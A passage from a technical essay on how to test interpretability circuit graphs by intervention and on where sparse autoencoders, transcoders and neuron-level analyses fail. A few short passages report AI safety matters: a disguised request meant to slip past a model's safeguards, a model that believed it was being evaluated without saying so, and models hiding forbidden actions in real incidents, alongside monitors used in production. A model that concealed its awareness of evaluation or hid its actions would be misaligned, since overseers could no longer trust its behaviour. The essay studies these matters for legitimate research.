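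Laptev and colleagues tested the matches on Gemma 2 2B by removing the matched latent and checking whether the later one switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Flow graphs also helped them steer the model away from a scientific topic by letting them make small changes in several layers instead of a large change in one.

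The causal evidence comes from the removals, not from the similarity scores. Even so, it is weak evidence about computation when the match is in the residual stream. If two autoencoders have learned the same direction, removing it at the earlier layer will weaken the later latent even if the layer in between does nothing.

Other methods choose matches differently. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs the latents of two layers one to one by comparing their weights, and finds that accurate matching becomes harder when more than 100 latents are active. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches latents by meaning and reports more pairs that a language model judges similar. It also tests whether one latent can replace its match in a reconstruction. Two latents can pass both tests even if neither affects the other.

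Matching latents by activity finds some links that decoder similarity misses, but two latents can also match because they share a cause. Balcells and colleagues report a similarity score of 0.458 between a layer-1 latent for words such as "cantonment" and a layer-2 latent for "Cantonese", but both may simply respond to the same opening letters.

Droste and colleagues measured how many causal links decoder similarity misses. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream and one in the next MLP output together predict a latent after that layer. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the later latent changed by at least two standard deviations. Of 38,125 strong effects, 88 per cent involved no pair of latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more. With a cutoff of 0.4, 62 per cent still involved no such pair.

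About 70 per cent of the candidates with high similarity between the MLP latent and the later one had a strong effect. In Gemma-3-4B, the 0.7 similarity cutoff missed 54 per cent of strong effects, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

Decoder similarity fails partly because it compares only the directions the two latents write, ignoring the direction the later latent reads. Nothing lies between the MLP output and the later autoencoder in this test, so removing an MLP latent changes the later latent's preactivation by the MLP latent's activation times $e_j \cdot d_i$. This dot product is a virtual weight, and it depends on the later latent's reading direction, $e_j$.

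## Testing an edge by intervention

An edge is a prediction about the original model, whether it comes from a gradient, a transcoder graph or a virtual weight. To test it, a researcher changes the upstream latent in that model, recomputes the later layers and measures how much the downstream latent and the output change. Circuit faithfulness can't replace this test, because it doesn't measure whether the edges are correct.

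For example, if the predicted drop is 1.0, a measured drop of 0.9 supports the edge, while a drop of 0.1 or a rise counts against it. Comparing preactivations is better than comparing activations, because once the downstream latent switches off, its activation stays at zero however much further its preactivation falls.

### Choosing the change

Multiplying a latent's activation $a$ by a factor $M$ changes it by $(M-1)a$. Removing the latent means setting $M = 0$, which changes its activation by $-a$. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress latents with $M = -1$, known as negative steering, which changes the activation by $-2a$, twice as much as removal. They often found that removal alone didn't meaningfully change the model's predictions, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But transcoder latents never have negative activations, so negative steering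 may push the residual stream into a state that ordinary text would not produce. Using a value from another prompt avoids this problem if the latent takes that value there. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues often had to insert latents at activations well above their typical level.

Large changes are also harder to predict. For the TopK pair where Li's ordinary gradient predictions had a large error for removing a latent, the median error was 0.781 for halving it, which is almost as large, but only 0.018 for scaling it to 0.9 of its value. For the ReLU pair on the same model and layers, the errors for halving and for scaling to 0.9 were 0.027 and 0.003. A small change therefore mainly tests whether the gradient is correct, while removal tests whether the gradient accounts for the latent's whole contribution.

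The researcher can change one latent or a whole supernode. Changing a supernode usually has a clearer effect, but the result is less informative about any single edge, and the effects of its latents may not add up. On autoencoders that Li trained, predictions that reapplied TopK had a median error of 0.05 for removing one latent, 0.29 for two and 0.46 for 16. The error grows because the model is nonlinear.

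The strength needed also differs between groups. In the acronym graph, the supernode for the letter A has a single latent, while the supernode for D has six. Suppressing the A supernode with $M = -1$ had a minor effect on the output, but $M = -5$ had a visible effect. A weak effect at one strength is therefore poor evidence against an edge. However, raising the strength until an effect appears makes the test easier to pass, so researchers should report the results for every strength they tried.

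Attention patterns can stay frozen or change in response to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues freeze them because their edges can't be used to predict where heads attend. Letting them change shows what the intervention does to the model under normal conditions. Any difference between the two results comes from changes in attention, so it is useful to run the test both ways.

### Constrained and iterative patching

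With a cross-layer transcoder, the researcher must also choose which layers to intervene in. If they subtract the latent's contribution at every layer it writes to as the model runs, they can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a latent in layer 2 writes one unit along some direction to the layer-2 MLP output and another unit to the layer-3 MLP output. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2, and the residual stream gains 2 units in total. If the researcher subtracts one unit at layer 2, the layer-3 MLP stops writing its unit. Subtracting another unit at layer 3 then leaves −1 in the stream, a drop of 3 instead of 2.

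Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the unmodified run, subtract the latent's contribution from each output in a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs at the resulting values. The model recomputes only the MLP layers after the range. In the example, a range covering layers 2 and 3 sets both outputs to 0, so the stream drops by the correct 2 units.

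The range also determines what the researcher can learn from the test. If it covers only layer 2, the researcher removes one unit and the layer-3 MLP responds by itself. A total drop of 2 confirms that layer 3 depends on what layer 2 wrote. If layer 3 had computed its unit from something else, the drop would be only 1. A longer range includes more of the latent's direct effect but leaves less for the model to compute. If the range covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed, and the researcher would learn nothing about how the MLP layers respond.

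Varying the end of the range can help locate where a latent acts. In the acronym graph, the latents for "Analytics" affect the output mainly through other latents in layer 13 and later. Suppressing them should therefore change the score of "DAG" by about the same amount wherever the range ends before layer 13. The effect should shrink as the range extends further, because the fixed MLP outputs prevent the later latents from passing the change on.

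Iterative patching lets a change spread within the range. After changing a latent, the researcher uses the transcoder to recompute the later latents in the range and inserts the resulting residual stream into the model where the range ends. This includes indirect effects, but only as the transcoder predicts them, and errors can build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing edges.

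### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose a transcoder graph has an edge of 1.2 from latent $A$ to latent $B$. If the researcher freezes attention and extends the range up to $B$'s layer, removing $A$ lowers $B$'s preactivation by 1.2, apart from any change in normalisation. This result depends only on the two latents' weights, $A$'s activation and the frozen attention, so it would be the same even if the transcoder misrepresented every MLP layer in the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe direct edges as nearly forced to pass this test, and guaranteed to pass with this choice of range.

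The effects downstream of $B$ are the informative part of the test. Suppose the graph also has an edge from $B$ to a third latent $C$, and one from $C$ to an output word. The original model doesn't contain $B$, only MLP layers that $B$ is meant to describe, so when $B$'s preactivation falls, those layers may not write less of what $C$ reads. If $C$ and the word's score fall as predicted, this is evidence that the MLP layers do what the transcoder represents. If $C$ doesn't change, the edge from $A$ to $B$ is still arithmetically correct, but it doesn't explain the output through $C$.

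The removal test of Droste and colleagues has the same limitation, because the change in the later latent's preactivation follows directly from the weights. They also count any sufficiently large change as a success, whether the later latent becomes more or less active. By contrast, an edge between two autoencoder latents with an MLP layer in between can fail, because the original MLP may not respond as the gradient predicts.

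Researchers should also test connections that the graph shows as weak or absent. In the Michael Jordan graph, one path to "basketball" starts from the word "sport" and another from the player's name. Suppressing the supernode on either path greatly changed the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path's supernode, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

### How well graphs predict interventions

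In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole supernodes, checked the direction of the effects and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Success under these conditions supports a graph's broad outline. They also tested the details in three ways. The first was the comparison showing that a latent's influence score predicts the effect of its removal on the output better than its direct edge or activation does.

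In the second test, they removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, holding each change over the latent's own layer and the next two. They then compared the relative change in each later latent with the graph's influence score for that pair, which adds up the strength of all paths between the two latents. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In the examples they plot, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

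So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others. But the result shows little about the size of an effect, because the correlation uses only ranks, and nothing about its sign, because both measures are absolute values. Direct edges probably also raise the correlation, since they pass the test almost automatically.

The third test applied matching perturbations to the original model and to the local replacement model, the version built for one prompt with error corrections. Attention was frozen in both. One layer after the intervention, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least

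$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

even if the predicted change has the best possible length. Most of the error at this point therefore seems to come from the direction of the change and not its size.

The discrepancies grow in later layers. Agreement in direction declines gradually, but the predicted size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is the cause, because the original model recomputes its normalisation denominators after a perturbation and the local replacement model does not.

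Larger transcoders also showed signs of slightly worse agreement in direction, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that a graph predicts interventions well. Per-layer transcoders agreed with the original model about as well in direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster over several layers.

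These results support using graphs to predict effects over a few layers. They give much less support for predicting the size of an effect many layers later, so a long chain needs its own intervention test, even if every step looks plausible.

### Tests on other models

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, ran 36,000 interventions on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They built graphs for 300 conversations with each of three kinds of autoencoder, one of which represents the average activation over a whole turn, and tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 along the upstream latent's decoder direction at every token of its turn, then measured the change in the downstream latent's preactivation. The change had the predicted sign in nearly 100 per cent of cases on average,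 and in at least 95 per cent on every graph.

The autoencoders in this experiment were five or more layers apart, with real MLP layers in between, so the result did not follow from the latents' weights alone. But the test covered only the strongest edges, and a vector of length 1 is probably small compared with the residual stream. The result is good evidence that the gradients have the right sign for small changes, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing a latent.

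The edge weights also correlated with the size of the effects, though less so in longer conversations. Der and colleagues attribute the decline to higher-order effects that a gradient leaves out. The comparison itself may also lower the correlation, because each edge weight includes the upstream latent's activation and an average over its turn, whereas the intervention has the same strength at every token. Two edges can therefore have different weights even if the same intervention produces the same effect, so perfect gradients would not necessarily give a correlation of 1.

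Mazur and colleagues compared the influence scores in their graphs with the effects of removing single latents from the original image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. Pairs with similar predicted influence, in the low or intermediate range, could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. Such a graph may help find the strongest connections, but its ranking of the weaker ones is unreliable.

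### Goodfire's replication

Another way to check a graph is to build one for a mechanism researchers already understand, such as how GPT-2 small picks a later year for the end of a war. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that MLP neurons together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares their account with a graph from a cross-layer transcoder whose token accuracy was 59 per cent.

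Goodfire's researchers built the graph from a single prompt about a war that began in 1711. They selected the latents with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. Then they measured how much each one directly promoted every possible year on about 100 prompts with different starting years. Many of these latents were clearly relevant. The one with the strongest edge to "18" fires on later years in texts with many dates, and promotes years after 12. But it can promote 62 even when the war started in 1790, whereas a correct comparison would promote only years after 90.

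The mismatch arises partly because the measure multiplies the latent's activation by a fixed set of inner products between its decoder directions and the output tokens. A new starting year can therefore make the latent's whole pattern stronger or weaker, but it can't change which years the latent promotes. The model can still compare years if different latents are active for different starting years. The latent that fires only for starting years close to 11 fits this explanation.

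Goodfire's results therefore support the graph's choice of latents but don't show how those latents work together. A more direct test would be to remove the latents on prompts with different starting years and check which outputs become more likely. The measure also omits any effect a latent has through later latents.

### Do effects agree across contexts?

An edge that passes the test on one prompt may fail on another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied how a latent's effect on the output varies between contexts. They removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits, using three kinds of autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. If a latent had the same effect in every context, these changes would point in nearly the same direction.

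Few latents had a single consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues selected one set of latents for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction, though the effects of 14 to 36 per cent, depending on the autoencoder, showed some low-dimensional structure. In a second set, active in tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt, only 3 of 239 latents had a consistent direction.

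A latent can be important without having a consistent effect on the logits. For example, a latent that helps the model copy words should raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to find the right label for a new list. Removing nine latents of the TopK autoencoder lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

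Hoang and colleagues measured changes in the output, so their results don't show how much edges between latents vary. The results do suggest that the last step of a circuit, from a latent to the output, needs testing on more than one prompt. Two thirds of the 239 latents fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for. The exact figures also depend on the method. The comparison of logit changes used the autoencoder's reconstruction without its error, so it describes a slightly altered model.

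### An order of checks for a claimed edge

1. Before intervening, write down the predicted sign and size of the effect, which latents should stay unchanged, and what the calculation held frozen.
2. Scale the upstream latent to 0.9 of its value and compare the change in the downstream preactivation with the prediction. A large mismatch often indicates a mistake in the code.
3. Remove the latent with attention frozen. For a direct edge between transcoder latents, a pass here is also mainly a check on the code.
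4. Measure latents two or more steps later and the output, using a range of layers that ends as early as possible.
5. Compare the effects with those of removing random latents that have similar activity.
6. Let the attention patterns change and check whether the effect on the output remains.
7. Repeat the test on new prompts where both latents are active. If the effect appears on only some of them, limit the claim to that kind of prompt.

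## When the edges mislead

A graph can mislead even if every edge passes an intervention test, because the tests cover only what the graph contains. Some failures come from saturated gradients, fixed attention patterns or interference between weights. Others come from the latents. The dictionary may have no latent for something the model uses, a latent may matter because it was inactive, or the latents may divide the computation differently than the model does.

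### Reconstruction error

A path traced back from the output ends when it reaches an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. This often happens halfway through the model.

Errors also distort the rest of the graph. In the two-dimensional example, removing the upstream latent lowers the downstream preactivation by 1.6, of which 1.2 comes directly and 0.4 through the MLP layer. Suppose the transcoder never learned a latent for the MLP's neuron. An error node then supplies the 0.4, and it stays constant whatever happens upstream. The edges into the downstream latent still add up to 1.5, but the graph now predicts that removing the upstream latent will lower the preactivation by only 1.2. This understates the effect by a quarter, and the upstream latent's own edge shows no sign of the problem.

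Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks for a macro that searches for passwords, but scrambles the spelling and capital letters to disguise the request. The model refuses anyway. Latents related to refusal are active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request. The transcoder was trained on more typical text and probably reconstructs such strings badly. This is a weakness for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

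The problem is easy to notice because it lowers the replacement and completeness scores, which Ameisen and colleagues use to flag prompts that their method handles poorly. Both scores summarise a whole graph, so it also helps to check how much of the input comes from errors at the tokens that matter.

The errors can contain much of what a model uses to predict text. According to Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Using autoencoders at several layers, as circuits require, could make this worse. Papers made the damage look small by reporting the loss on a linear scale, where an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is a much bigger setback. Leo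 Gao largely agreed, while Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for converting a loss into compute. The figures are rough and describe older autoencoders. Adding the errors back, as circuit methods do, restores the model's output but doesn't explain what the errors contribute.

Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. For circuits built from autoencoders, Marks and colleagues partly address the problem by computing edges into the error nodes as well as out of them. A path can then continue through an error, though nobody can interpret what the error carries. A researcher could also build a graph for the disguised request rewritten in normal spelling. That graph would probably have fewer errors, but the model might recognise the plain version through a different mechanism.

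### Silent latents

Attribution graphs have nodes only for active latents. If latent A keeps latent B inactive, B has no node, so the graph can't show the inhibitory edge from A to B.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues encountered this when they studied hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model invents an answer, we need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" latents, but the graph for that answer leaves out these inactive latents by default.

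Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" latent gets an input of 3 from the form of a question and −5 from a latent for well-known names. For a question about Michael Jordan, its preactivation is −2, so it stays off. For a question about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, the −5 is missing and the latent is active at 3. The graph for the Jordan question contains neither the latent nor the −5 input that kept it off.

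The researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing pairs of prompts like these and examining latents active on at least one of the two. Once they know which latent to look for, they can add it to the graph for Jordan. A silent latent's preactivation is still a sum of linear contributions, so one more backward pass gives all its incoming edges, including the −5. Ameisen and colleagues expect contrasting pairs to be central to many analyses. However, someone has to guess the right contrast, whereas an ordinary attribution graph needs no hypothesis. The comparison also misses any latent that is silent on both prompts.

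Searching without a hypothesis is difficult because tens of millions of latents are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for latents that would become active if one other latent were removed. In the example, removing the latent for well-known names raises the preactivation from −2 to 3, so the search would find the "can't answer" latent. It would miss a latent with two suppressors. If two name latents each contributed −5, the preactivation would be −7, and removing either one would only raise it to −2.

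Inactive latents don't appear in a graph, and nothing in the graph shows that they are missing. The best warning is probably an intervention that does more than the graph predicts, such as when removing a latent with little influence in the graph changes the answer or activates latents that weren't there. Averaging over more text doesn't solve the problem, because ERA and TWERA also miss reliable inhibition.

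### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a dictionary has several narrow latents instead of one general latent. Haiku's "during" latents are an example. None of them was active on all twelve test prompts, and each may respond to a different kind of context in which the word is likely.

Splitting makes it risky to generalise from a single edge. A latent for historical periods might drive one of the "during" latents on one prompt but not on the next, where the model may be doing the same thing through a neighbouring latent. Grouping latents into supernodes solves this for one graph, but different members of the group are active on different prompts, which makes it hard to test whether a mechanism is general. Ameisen and colleagues add that their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a latent fires.

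Absorption is a related problem in which a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires on them instead. For example, a latent for US cities might fire on every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have latents of their own.

The penalty on active latents encourages one latent to take over part of another's role. Suppose the activation for "elephant" has one component for words that start with E and another for the animal. A dictionary with a separate latent for each component needs two active latents to reconstruct it. If the elephant latent learns to write both components, it can reconstruct the activation just as well alone. The "starts with E" latent can then stay off for this word, so its edge to the output disappears.

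To study absorption, Chanin and colleagues devised a task in 2024 in which a model names the first letter of a word. An experiment on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model used this task to see what a circuit would miss. The prompts all asked about words that start with E, and the score was the logit for "E" minus the average logit for the other 25 letters. Each layer-5 latent's attribution was its activation multiplied by its gradient. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two latents had attributions about ten times as large as the rest, so a small circuit would naturally keep those two. But on about a fifth of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", some other latent had the highest attribution.

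The missing latents would also be hard to find by similarity. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main latents in only 6 per cent of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of latents in general. This is evidence against simple absorption, because a latent that had absorbed the general one should partly share its direction. The missing latents could be backups that take over when the main ones are off, but the experiment didn't test this. It also ranked latents without removing any, so the two-latent circuit may still give the right letter on many of the prompts counted as failures.

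Researchers should therefore report an average attribution together with the share of prompts on which the circuit contains the most important latent, which they can calculate from the attributions they already have for each prompt. Changing the dictionary is harder. A smaller dictionary has more general latents but leaves more of the computation in the errors. Several groups have proposed Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that general and specific latents can exist together. Others train a second autoencoder to find what related latents have in common. Ameisen and colleagues think some kind of hierarchy is probably necessary, because the right level of detail depends on what a researcher wants to know.

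### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output accurately through a different mechanism from the layer's own. This may have happened in the cross-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, where early latents write directly to many later layers, skipping the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark latents that appears in the per-layer graph.

The training loss gives a reason to expect such shortcuts. Suppose seven layers in a row each write one unit along the same direction. A cross-layer transcoder could use seven latents, each with a decoder of length 1, or a single early latent that writes to all seven layers. The single latent's decoder directions, joined into one vector, have length $\sqrt{7}$. If every latent has activation $a$, the penalties are

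$$7\lambda\tanh(ca) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\tanh(\sqrt{7}\,ca)$$

With $ca = 1$, these come to $5.3\lambda$ and $0.99\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct the MLP outputs equally well, so training favours the single latent. The reconstruction term compares outputs only on ordinary runs of the model. It doesn't measure whether layer 7 would still write its unit if something removed the signal at layer 4.

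A latent reads the residual stream at one layer and one token position and applies one threshold, so it can serve as a shortcut past a later step only if the early stream at that token already determines what the later layer will write. This is true of a fixed association such as Copenhagen and Denmark, but not of information that an attention head brings in afterwards. A graph is therefore more likely to collapse a recalled fact than a step that combines several parts of the prompt.

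An intervention in the middle of the chain can expose a shortcut. Suppose layer 5 writes "Denmark" only because it reads "Copenhagen" from the stream. If a researcher erases the Copenhagen signal after layer 4, the original model stops writing "Denmark" at layer 5, but the cross-layer replacement still writes it because the layer-1 latent has already fired. Latents with strong decoder directions across many layers are the most worth testing. In the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly through to the last layer, and most fall in between.

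Ameisen and colleagues defend the shorter paths as easier to read and less likely to break. If a per-layer dictionary had a 10 per cent chance of missing each latent in a chain of seven, the whole chain would appear only 48 per cent of the time.

They also hope that the transcoder stays close to the model because its training text is varied and it has to reproduce every layer's MLP output, not only the final prediction. But they acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function and be wrong on unusual inputs. When it matters which layer performed a computation, a per-layer graph of the same prompt is a sensible check.

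### Whether another dictionary would give the same edges

A dictionary's initial weights are random and depend on a number called the seed, so two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds can end up with different latents. The edges would then differ too, because each edge depends on one latent's decoder direction and another's encoder direction.

Some of these differences would be harmless. Suppose one dictionary has a single Texas latent with an edge of 1.2 to a latent for saying "Austin". Another might split it into two latents that fire together, with edges of 0.7 and 0.5. Someone who matched the latents one by one would report that neither edge matched the original, although the two sum to 1.2. A fair test would be to train two transcoders that differ only in their random seed, build graphs for the same prompts, compare the summed edges between groups of latents, and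 check whether both graphs predict the same results for interventions.

*Circuit Tracing* compares transcoders of different sizes and types. These comparisons show that larger dictionaries have narrower latents, but they don't isolate the effect of the seed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions that different teams mapping the same model reported different results, though it describes latents rather than edges. We should probably treat individual edges as properties of the model and the dictionary together.

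Broad groups seem more robust. A cross-layer transcoder revealed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and colleagues found the same path in Gemma 2 2B. Arora and colleagues then found it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training any dictionary. Because these are different models, the agreement isn't direct evidence about seeds, but it would be surprising if the grouping were only an artifact of one transcoder.

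### Neurons instead of latents

Arora and colleagues used the model's own MLP neurons, which avoid several of these problems because they don't depend on a second training run and leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that neurons respond to unrelated things and that circuits built from them are enormous, as they were in Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject-verb agreement.

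Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work measured neurons in the wrong place. An MLP layer passes each neuron's input through a nonlinearity, then multiplies the activations by a final matrix. Earlier comparisons used the components of the output vector. There is no particular reason for an individual component to mean anything, because the model would work equally well with any rotation of that vector. The activations before the matrix are better candidates because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

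They tested this on the subject-verb sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, in the experiment that compared RelP with integrated gradients. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output components. With integrated gradients, circuits of autoencoder latents still needed somewhat fewer units than circuits of neurons, but RelP eliminated that difference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and setting those neurons to their averages in the full model removed almost all of its preference for the correct verb. The comparison was fair to the latents because the circuits could include error terms as extra nodes. Experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the same conclusion.

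Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored up to 500,000 possible edges per example. They needed about 100,000 of those edges to get above 80 per cent faithfulness, so a circuit can have few neurons and still have far too many edges to read.

Their case study used 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that match those in Haiku's graph. Changing the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six, and suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with capitals of other states. A single neuron in layer 23, which responds to "is" in statements about state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

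There is still a case for using latents. The 23 neurons are a small, favourable selection from 257, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their numerical comparison covers autoencoders on one grammatical task and doesn't include transcoders. Neurons also exist only in MLP layers, so they can't replace latents in the residual stream or attention outputs.

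Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons and found both kinds of transcoder much better on measures of interpretability and accuracy. But they set every neuron below a cutoff to zero, which introduces errors that the original neurons don't have. Arora and colleagues object that they left out the simplest comparison, which is to use the same tracing method with all the neurons in place of the transcoder. This criticism seems fair. Latents may well be easier to interpret, but sparsity alone no longer justifies training them.

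In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues more broadly that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first untangling them with a second model. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

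*Zoom In* made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata, who worked on the paper, now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, because it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

The essay *I Can See Everything* points out that the 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI judged interpretable, which came from GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools have clearly made a difference, but the percentages also depend on what counts as one meaning and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single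 meaning too loosely and told reporters that some of its examples still look like mixtures.

Nanda's other concern is that understanding what a neuron responds to doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could do something important in combination with another. Clean neurons would make the nodes of a graph easier to label but wouldn't remove the need for edges. Goodfire has since added evidence that the nodes may be few. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent in a model whose MLP layers are divided into separate experts.

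### How researchers judge the approach now

Two of the groups that did most to develop these methods have since lowered their ambitions for them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure whether a method helps.

Anthropic continued to use attribution graphs but looked for tools whose results are easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it wrote that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs had taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". It introduced an alternative in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in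 *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

A written description is much quicker to use than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it describes what an activation contains, not which earlier activations produced it. Like a graph, a description can also be unfaithful. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

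In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. A full understanding of this kind has proved hard to achieve. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and the study of models at other levels of abstraction.

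The reasons are partly urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Models have also behaved badly in real incidents, including cyberattacks and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

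This is a judgement about which work will be useful soonest, not evidence that gradients between latents give wrong answers. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Written descriptions suit the first question, but answering the second still requires some way of tracing influence from the prompt to the action.
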